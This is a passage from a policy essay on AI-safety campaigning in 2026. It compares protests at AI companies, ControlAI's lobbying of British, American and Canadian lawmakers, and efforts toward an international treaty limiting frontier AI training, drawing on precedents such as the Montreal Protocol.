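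The condition also covers every major developer in the world. If there were eight, each with an independent 90% chance of promising, the chance that all eight would promise is about 43%. At 70% each, it falls to about 6%. The chances are not actually independent, and Trazzi is relying on this. He hopes that each public promise makes the next one easier to give and harder to refuse. It might, at least among companies that compete for the same researchers and face the same reporters. It is harder to see why a developer in China would be embarrassed to refuse.

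Conditional promises probably would not produce a pause by themselves, but they could still be useful. A government considering a compulsory pause would know which companies had said they could accept one, and those companies would find it awkward to lobby against it later. Voters and staff would also know which companies had refused.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, argued on the day of the share sale that the company should lobby governments and coordinate with other companies to establish a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. He also told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to do such work itself. A company can start lobbying without waiting for others to go first. But even Coxon said, outside Anthropic's office, that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action" (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private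 giants*, 2026).

### Which company to press

The marches in March and July each went to three companies, but a hunger striker can sit outside only one. Reichstadter chose Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, though the most reckless one might seem the more natural target.

Trazzi defended the choice of Anthropic in a comment under Reichstadter's LessWrong statement, shortly before starting his own strike. He conceded that protesting outside the most reckless company seemed to make more sense at first glance, but he expected OpenAI to remove Reichstadter sooner because StopAI protesters had already chained themselves up there and got into trouble. Anthropic employs many people who care about safety, and he thought a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them that he would not start elsewhere. He believed such employees and Amazon, an investor, had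 been the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. He also argued that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI risk so often that he would look inconsistent if the company treated a striker badly, and that Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.

This fits King and McDonnell's finding that companies with a responsible image attract more boycotts. The hunger strike did not go as Trazzi hoped, though, since Anthropic's leaders gave no response in 30 days. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* had predicted something like this. The commenter thought a hunger strike could work by forcing the company to act or by drawing public attention, but ruled out forcing Anthropic to act. The commenter also doubted it would draw much attention, because AI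 safety was not about to become a major public concern and Anthropic was not even the best-known company neglecting it. The commenter was right about Anthropic, but the prediction about public concern looks worse a year later, when Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, although it took an insider to get that attention.

Gilad's worry about holding back only the careful company is a much stronger objection to Reichstadter's demand than to Trazzi's, because Trazzi asks for a conditional pause, which would let a company keep going until its rivals stop.

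A separate argument favours pressing whichever company is ahead. The leader can lose a few months and recover, whereas a company that is already behind might never catch up, and rivals cite the leader as their reason to hurry. In 2025 this argument might have pointed protesters to a different company. By November 2026, Anthropic had completed the largest share offering in history, and Coxon counted it among the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027. Protesters outside its office were therefore pressing a company that was both a leader and, by its own description, careful, which makes it a better target than it was when Reichstadter began his protest there.

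The best reason to press the least careful company is that the conditional pause requires every major developer to join, so the least willing one decides whether anything happens. If Anthropic and DeepMind promised and xAI refused, nobody would have to stop. An easy promise from a sympathetic chief executive is therefore useful mainly for putting pressure on the others. Stop the AI Race used Hassabis's answer this way in March, when it told the other three chief executives that he had taken the first step and it was now their turn. But the group marched to xAI in March and left the company off its route in July. If Musk is the least likely to agree, the campaign needs some way to get him to agree, and a march every few months doesn't seem likely to do that.

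### Whether protest puts off sympathetic staff

Critics of these protests worry about alienating employees who already agree that AI is dangerous. These employees are the people most able to object to a risky training run, and they may stop listening if someone outside their office accuses them of endangering the human race. When Reichstadter ended his strike, he called the companies' work a "malignant conspiracy". Financial Express, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that Trazzi led the crowd at the July march in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. Employees who worry about AI but admire their boss might well have sided with the boss.

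Violence makes protesting at AI companies harder. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat. Transformer reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but employees who remember the attack may be frightened by even a peaceful crowd outside their office.

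Trazzi replies that confrontation starts conversations inside the company. He said that if Anthropic's guards had dragged a hunger striker away, its staff would have argued about it far more than OpenAI's would. He also says that his own strike won support from DeepMind employees, and he repeats this claim in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, his announcement of a documentary about the strike. He doesn't say there how many employees supported him, and he has an obvious interest in believing that they did.

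Little else is on record about how staff reacted. At a protest against military AI outside OpenAI in early 2026, a reporter watched people he took to be employees go in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. They may have been hostile, embarrassed or in a hurry. David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable, an announced speaker for the march in March, questioned in November how much the demonstrations would influence Anthropic's employees. He said some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, the protests are not driving those employees away, because they were never close to being persuaded.

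Employees have responded more visibly to a colleague's resignation. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly backed his comments, and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, spoke up in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The support Trazzi reports from DeepMind staff was private. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Coxon resigned a year after the fast, when the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed many people in the industry. But it suggests that a colleague's resignation can prompt employees to speak publicly more easily than an outsider's fast.

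Trying to spare the staff's feelings can also limit a campaign's support. Transformer argues that hedged demands such as "pause if everyone else does too" can rally only so many people, while anger at billionaire executives is widespread. The campaign's demand is mild enough for an Anthropic researcher to support, but a crowd large enough to worry a politician will probably want a harsher message.

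The campaigners also haven't settled what they want sympathetic employees to do. Trazzi's argument for striking at Anthropic depended on worried staff staying and arguing with their managers, but protesters at the September march asked employees to quit. If the most worried employees leave, the company may lose researchers it can't easily replace, but fewer people inside will care about the next hunger strike.

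## The case for pressing national lawmakers

A company can take back a promise, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it dropped the commitment to pause from its safety rules, but it can't repeal a law. A legislature can also threaten every company in its territory with fines or prison, including those whose chief executives would never have promised anything. ControlAI presses lawmakers for this reason, and because it believes that nobody has told most of them about the danger and that many will act once somebody does.

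Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, calls lawmakers' ignorance of the risk of extinction from AI the "awareness gap". He argues that preventing superintelligence would take money and years of diplomatic effort, which governments won't commit until they understand why it is needed. When ControlAI started, almost nobody was talking to lawmakers directly about extinction risk. He reports that his staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk and leave with their support. If he is right, the main obstacle is ignorance, which is much easier to overcome than hostility.

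Miotti wants lawmakers to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published the week after Jacob Coxon resigned, he dismisses the chief executives' calls for "pacing" AI development. He thinks developing superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the threat, and that governments have to prohibit it worldwide while other AI development continues. That overstates the case against slowing down, because even a year's delay would give legislatures another year to act, but companies can end a voluntary slowdown whenever they like.

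### From a cold email to an act of Parliament

The first step of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is to write policies. ControlAI has produced a policy plan for this, *A Narrow Path*, and draft bills for Britain and the United States. The second step is to take the policies to lawmakers and others, which ControlAI says any citizen or organisation can do.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza and a co-author divide the work with lawmakers into five stages. Staff write to a lawmaker they have never met. If they get a meeting, they explain the risk of extinction. They then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement, later to speak about it in public, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by proposing an amendment.

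Miotti expects each success to make the next one easier. A lawmaker is more willing to take a meeting if colleagues have already signed, and staff in a new country can point to the dozens of British politicians who agree with them.

### The British record

ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. In a pilot of less than three months, more than 20 backed its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. It had more than 110 supporters by January 2026 and 125 by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. About three employees did this work.

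Ninety-three of the 125 lawmakers sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

Of the politicians who met ControlAI, 48.5% went on to sign, excluding those who already supported the cause or signed without a meeting. This is a high rate for a stranger asking a politician to say that AI could cause human extinction. But politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to win over half of Parliament by briefing all of it.

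Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month up to January 2026, then at most five a month until May. Miotti later commented that more than 130 lawmakers publicly supported its campaigns. These figures are rough, and staff may have been working on amendments and bills instead of collecting signatures, but the figures don't yet show that each signature makes the next one easier to get.

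ControlAI's supporters have also raised the subject in Parliament, and the House of Lords debated it twice in January 2026. In a cautious answer on 26 January, the government told peers that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable, and that its AI Security Institute was helping it to assess the risks (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

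### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. It would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

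UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow a minister to order a shutdown only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and failing to do so would be a crime.

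NC12 dealt only with emergencies that had already begun, in systems that many people or essential services in Britain were using, so it would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. The provision closest to ControlAI's main concern would have required the government to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

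The Commons debated the amendment and many others on 16 June, and Sobel spoke, as a transcript on Westminster Brief shows. MPs never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes on amendments that day. One was on a strategy for digital sovereignty and another was on a register of hostile foreign powers. The third was on sharing data with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

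The bill then went to the House of Lords without NC12. On 14 July the minister there described the bill's other "last-resort levers", which are powers to direct regulators and companies when national security is at risk. The minister's examples included making an organisation remove an intruder from its network. According to Westminster Brief, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in the bill.

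Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed another "kill switch" amendment in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

On 8 September Sobel went much further and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict anything that could help someone build such a system. This definition avoids setting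 a threshold for intelligence, but a regulator would have to predict what a system could do to the state before the system was finished.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November. Bills that individual MPs introduce rarely become law, and Mondaq expected this one to make little further progress without the government's backing.

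### The United States, Canada and Germany

In the United States, ControlAI had little more than one full-time employee on this work. In about nine months, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. It also gave offices of both parties a draft bill to ban superintelligence.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on which ControlAI had advised, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. It would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train an AI system using more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁵ operations. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according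 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this is ControlAI's doing. Sanders had already proposed a ban on new data centres in March, and the summer's break-ins had frightened many politicians who had never met a campaigner. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) said it was still unclear what they would do about AI. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

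With only one employee in Canada, ControlAI met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months. Committees in both houses of parliament have since heard evidence on the risk of extinction, much of it from people at ControlAI and allied groups. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, but Miotti reports only briefings there. The method clearly gets meetings outside Britain, but that is only the second of its five stages.

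### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author judged whether ControlAI's 125 signatures were a good result by comparing it with eight other British campaigns that sought public commitments, mostly from parliamentarians. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. For each campaign, they recorded the number of supporters, how long recruitment took, how many staff worked on Parliament, and its starting advantages.

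They also declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some ControlAI staff that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI commented on their draft, and their figures for its campaign come from its publications and staff. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

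The rates below are calculated from their figures. They exclude the Palestine Solidarity Campaign because it signed up local councillors, and Greenpeace because it mainly collected pledges from voters.

| Campaign and starting year | What supporters signed or joined | Supporters per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Statement on extinction risk and AI regulation | 94 | 31 |
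| The Big Ask (2005) | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Call for a referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Support for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2021) | Open letters against climate policies | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Group of Conservatives with broad green principles | 9 | 2–3 |
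| Results UK (1986) | Parliamentary groups on international development | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well on both measures despite a harder start than the others. Its founders included no insiders, it had no celebrity supporters, and the public was not already worried about the issue. When it began, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

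ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour depends partly on how staff and supporters are counted. The claim that ControlAI's direct briefings won more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents holds only if Zero Hour had two people working on Parliament, and the estimate is one or two. ControlAI's total also includes members of the devolved legislatures, whereas Zero Hour's includes only Westminster members. If only MPs are counted, each campaign recruited about 35 a year.

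The figures also cover different lengths of time, with ControlAI's first 16 months set against more than five years of Zero Hour. Most campaigns probably sign up the easiest people first, so it would be fairer to compare the first 16 months of each.

The larger difficulty is that the campaigns asked for different things. A Conservative MP risks almost nothing by joining a group with broad environmental principles. lgonza and the co-author place ControlAI's request towards the demanding end because it is specific and somewhat controversial. The statement's opening sentences do take some nerve to sign, but its only request is that Britain keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise, so a Labour MP could sign without supporting a ban, a pause or anything else her leaders opposed.

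The September letter to Burnham is better evidence of support, because it asked for an actual ban. About 70 people signed it, not many fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. But signing a letter to the prime minister doesn't oblige anyone to vote against him. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for a referendum on the European Union. That is a much larger concession, in Luders's sense, than a signature. The MPs who sponsored NC12 never had to choose whether to defy their party in a vote.

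### What came between the signatures and the Climate Change Act

Of the eight campaigns, ControlAI would most like to resemble the Big Ask, because it ended in a law of a kind no country had passed before. The environmental group Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to demand binding national limits on climate pollution. An early day motion supporting it was signed by 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons. MPs sign such motions to show support, and the Commons hardly ever debates them, so signing required very little of the MPs.

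Besides the motion, the campaign included letters to MPs from about 200,000 people and a coalition of more than 100 organisations that Friends of the Earth helped to form. Eighteen months after the launch, the government put a climate change bill in the Queen's Speech, its list of the laws it intended to pass. Even with the government's majority behind it and a share of Parliament's time, the bill took two more years to become law, in November 2008.

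By this measure ControlAI is behind. lgonza and the co-author compare its 125 signatures in 16 months with the 18 months the Big Ask took to get into the Queen's Speech. ControlAI's campaign reached 18 months in June 2026, when NC12 failed to get a vote, and three months later the government turned down ControlAI's bill. The comparison is a little harsh, because most politicians in 2005 already accepted that climate change was real, while ControlAI had to explain its subject from the beginning.

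A campaign that relies on signatures alone can stall for years. Zero Hour has 246 supporters at Westminster, more than twice as many as ControlAI had in May, but its bill has not become law. A bill usually becomes law in Britain only if ministers adopt it, and ControlAI has mostly briefed backbench MPs and peers, while the AI industry concentrates on ministers. ControlAI's supporters can embarrass the government and keep the subject under discussion, but they can't make it give a bill parliamentary time.

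### Lawmakers without voters

A common objection is that persuading a lawmaker achieves little if her voters don't care about the issue. She may believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, but she also has to think about hospitals, housing and the next election. If she defies her party over AI and her voters don't notice, she risks her career and gains no votes. PauseAI's case for organising the public starts from much the same worry.

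ControlAI accepts much of this. When a reader argued that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could solve the problem, Miotti replied that he completely agreed, and that ControlAI informs both the public and lawmakers. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used its online tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages in Britain and the United States. It has also worked with video makers who have more than 20 million subscribers between them.

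In Britain, however, the public side of the campaign is still small. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, or about 15 per constituency, whereas the Big Ask had about 300 letter-writers per constituency. lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails won only five to ten of the 125 signatures.

This can also count in ControlAI's favour, since it shows that lawmakers will sign with hardly any pressure from voters. A large public campaign doesn't guarantee commitments from politicians either. Before the 2024 election, Greenpeace used around 2,500 trained volunteers to collect 223,737 pledges from voters, but its supporters sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates. Briefing lawmakers directly doesn't depend on supporters contacting them.

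But the objection is about what happens after politicians sign. ControlAI has shown that three people with a good briefing can get a politician to the third of its five stages, and sometimes to the fifth. Persuading her to vote against her own government is harder, and 15 emails are unlikely to do it.

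## The case for pressing diplomats at international summits

If Congress banned superintelligence, American companies would have to stop, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would not. This is why PauseAI argues for a treaty. It doesn't expect any country to halt alone while countries are competing to develop AI, so it argues that governments have to stop together. A few countries can begin such a treaty at a summit and others can join later, so PauseAI wants campaigners to get their own politicians to open negotiations.

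Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but no other country did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the researchers admit that nobody knows how far today's best systems are from superintelligence. Six months could matter a great deal at the right moment, but it would not be long enough to solve a research problem that MIRI thinks may take decades.

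### Blinding lasers and CFCs

PauseAI offers two precedents. The first is a 1995 protocol, adopted at a conference in Vienna, that forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of a ban in the 1980s, and the Red Cross spent years gathering medical and military experts to support it. The Pentagon accepted the ban only weeks before the conference. A Chinese state company was offering a blinding laser for sale that year.

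The ban on blinding lasers is encouraging for AI campaigners in one way, because governments banned the weapon before armies had used it widely, and the countries developing it agreed. But they gave up very little. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the protocol does not prohibit blinding that happens as a side effect. There are no inspectors and little need for them, since a country that cheated would gain only a cruel weapon of limited use, whereas one that cheated on a superintelligence ban might expect to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

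CFCs are a better comparison because real industries depended on them. They were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when two chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

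A small group of governments, including Canada and the Nordic countries, had pushed for controls on CFCs from early on, much as PauseAI describes. The Montreal Protocol also gave others reasons to join, because members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments signed before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica, a precedent campaigners can cite when opponents ask for proof first.

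The comparison with CFCs is weaker on the cost to companies. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only around 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. A frontier AI company has no replacement for its next model, although it could keep selling its current one.

Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such evidence, so inspectors would have to look for the chips. In neither case did governments give up a technology they expected to decide which of them would be most powerful.

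### What MIRI would ask governments to sign

MIRI's draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The agreement would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The draft's main rule limits how much computation anyone can use to train a system. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the starting limit in the Sanders bill and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing systems.

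To enforce this, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners used them. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and roughly two years to reach the upper one.

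The draft also restricts research, which will probably be its most unpopular part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If a system takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, in five years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Unless the research stopped, the limits would have to keep falling until inspectors were checking home computers. Scher and colleagues think restricting the research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

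A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly other action to disrupt its project. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. It argues that one company controlling superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. That is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it will not persuade a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

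They also admit that the political will doesn't exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. A diplomat could agree to those first steps much more easily than to the whole draft.

### Four summits

The governments that might sign such an agreement have met regularly since November 2023, when Britain invited them to Bletchley Park. All the texts in this table are voluntary.

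| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, including severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
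| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

A small group from PauseAI protested at Bletchley and called for a global pause. The summit's declaration didn't mention a pause, but it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and both the American and Chinese governments signed it. Campaigners have not won a stronger joint statement of the danger at any summit since.

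Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI held protests in about a dozen countries, asking the ministers due to attend to regulate frontier AI. In London, protesters stood outside the government department responsible for technology. This was a sensible location because ministers settle their positions before they travel.

The Seoul summit also produced the promise that came closest to a pause. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits, and to publish their rules by the Paris summit. Several companies published theirs in the last days before that summit, so the deadline had some effect. But nobody could punish a company that changed its mind, and Anthropic faced no legal penalty when it removed its own pause commitment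 in 2026.

The hosts of the Paris summit changed its name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". PauseAI again protested in several countries, asking governments to put safety back at the centre. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against excessive regulation. A year later, New Delhi hosted the "AI Impact Summit". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI, yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little of its signatories. The protest that made headlines in New Delhi was about a trade deal with the United States rather than AI safety. Members of the opposition Congress party's youth wing took off their shirts inside the venue.

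The number of signatures grew while the warnings became weaker. Roughly the opposite happened at a separate series of meetings on military AI, where fewer countries signed a more concrete text. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a modest plan in earlier years. In February 2026, the organisers proposed a text with 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and neither the United States nor China did, according to InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026). A UN researcher who advised on the process said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was still voluntary. Tension between the United States and its European allies also put some of them off.

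### The Red Lines deadline and the United Nations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI to do.

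Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, and none is in sight before the end of the year. The closest thing to a response was a call for control of frontier AI, published on 21 September by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Twenty-two leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed certain thresholds of ability. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

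Stubb and Støre also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb wants the United States and China to join later, and a milder text may make that easier. This is awkward for PauseAI because a small group of countries has started a process, as it hoped, but without asking for the pause it wants. However, Stubb personally favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and MIRI's agreement would need something similar.

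The United Nations has its own process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A month earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious ..." (dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

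At the Special Summit on AI Safety that Barbados hosted in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to produce a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline is almost a year after the one in the Red Lines call. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, so he won't be in office to enforce it. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance.

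The Barbados summit also revealed a difference between campaigners and some of their likely allies. Its closing document urged governments and investors to spend more on building AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared pools of AI chips for countries that have few. Many small states fear being left without AI as well as being harmed by it. A demand to stop AI altogether would not satisfy both sides, but a treaty that offered these states access to safe systems in return for limits on training might. MIRI's draft treaty allows for this.

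### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the most powerful governments are also the hardest for campaigners to reach. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence as campaigners use the word.

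Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, however much the two countries compete (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is a kind of red line, though not an entirely new one, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for AI to stay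 under human control but described no specific safety mechanism.

On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. He seems willing to bargain with Xi but refuses anything that looks like a world regulator. A campaign for a US–China agreement therefore has slightly better prospects with him than one for a new UN agency.

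Even the incident channel needs domestic action first. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

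### Protesting where nobody votes

The most obvious objection to targeting summits is that their declarations bind no one. The record supports this objection, since three years of meetings have not stopped a single training run. Defenders can reply that the convention on ozone that governments signed in Vienna in 1985 required no cuts in CFCs either, yet they agreed to cuts in Montreal two years later. But the AI summit declarations became vaguer over the slightly longer period between Bletchley and New Delhi.

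Delegates also have little freedom to respond to a crowd. Their governments decide beforehand what they may accept, and an American official who returned from Geneva with a moratorium that Trump had not approved would have achieved nothing. Protesters have little to threaten delegates with, since a Swiss marcher can't vote in an American election and diplomats have no customers who could boycott them. Chinese citizens have no competitive national election in which to punish their leaders over AI.

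Protesters can still disrupt the meeting, as they did in Seattle in 1999, when crowds kept delegates from reaching the opening of the World Trade Organization's talks. The talks collapsed a few days later, although quarrels between governments were also a major cause. The Seattle protesters opposed the trade deal, so a failed meeting suited many of them, but AI campaigners want governments to reach an agreement. If they blocked a summit, they would mainly hurt the host, which is often on their side, and help any government that wanted no rules.

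Large, peaceful crowds have not been enough either. Tens of thousands of people marched during the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, which more than 100 leaders attended, but the leaders agreed only to a voluntary accord.

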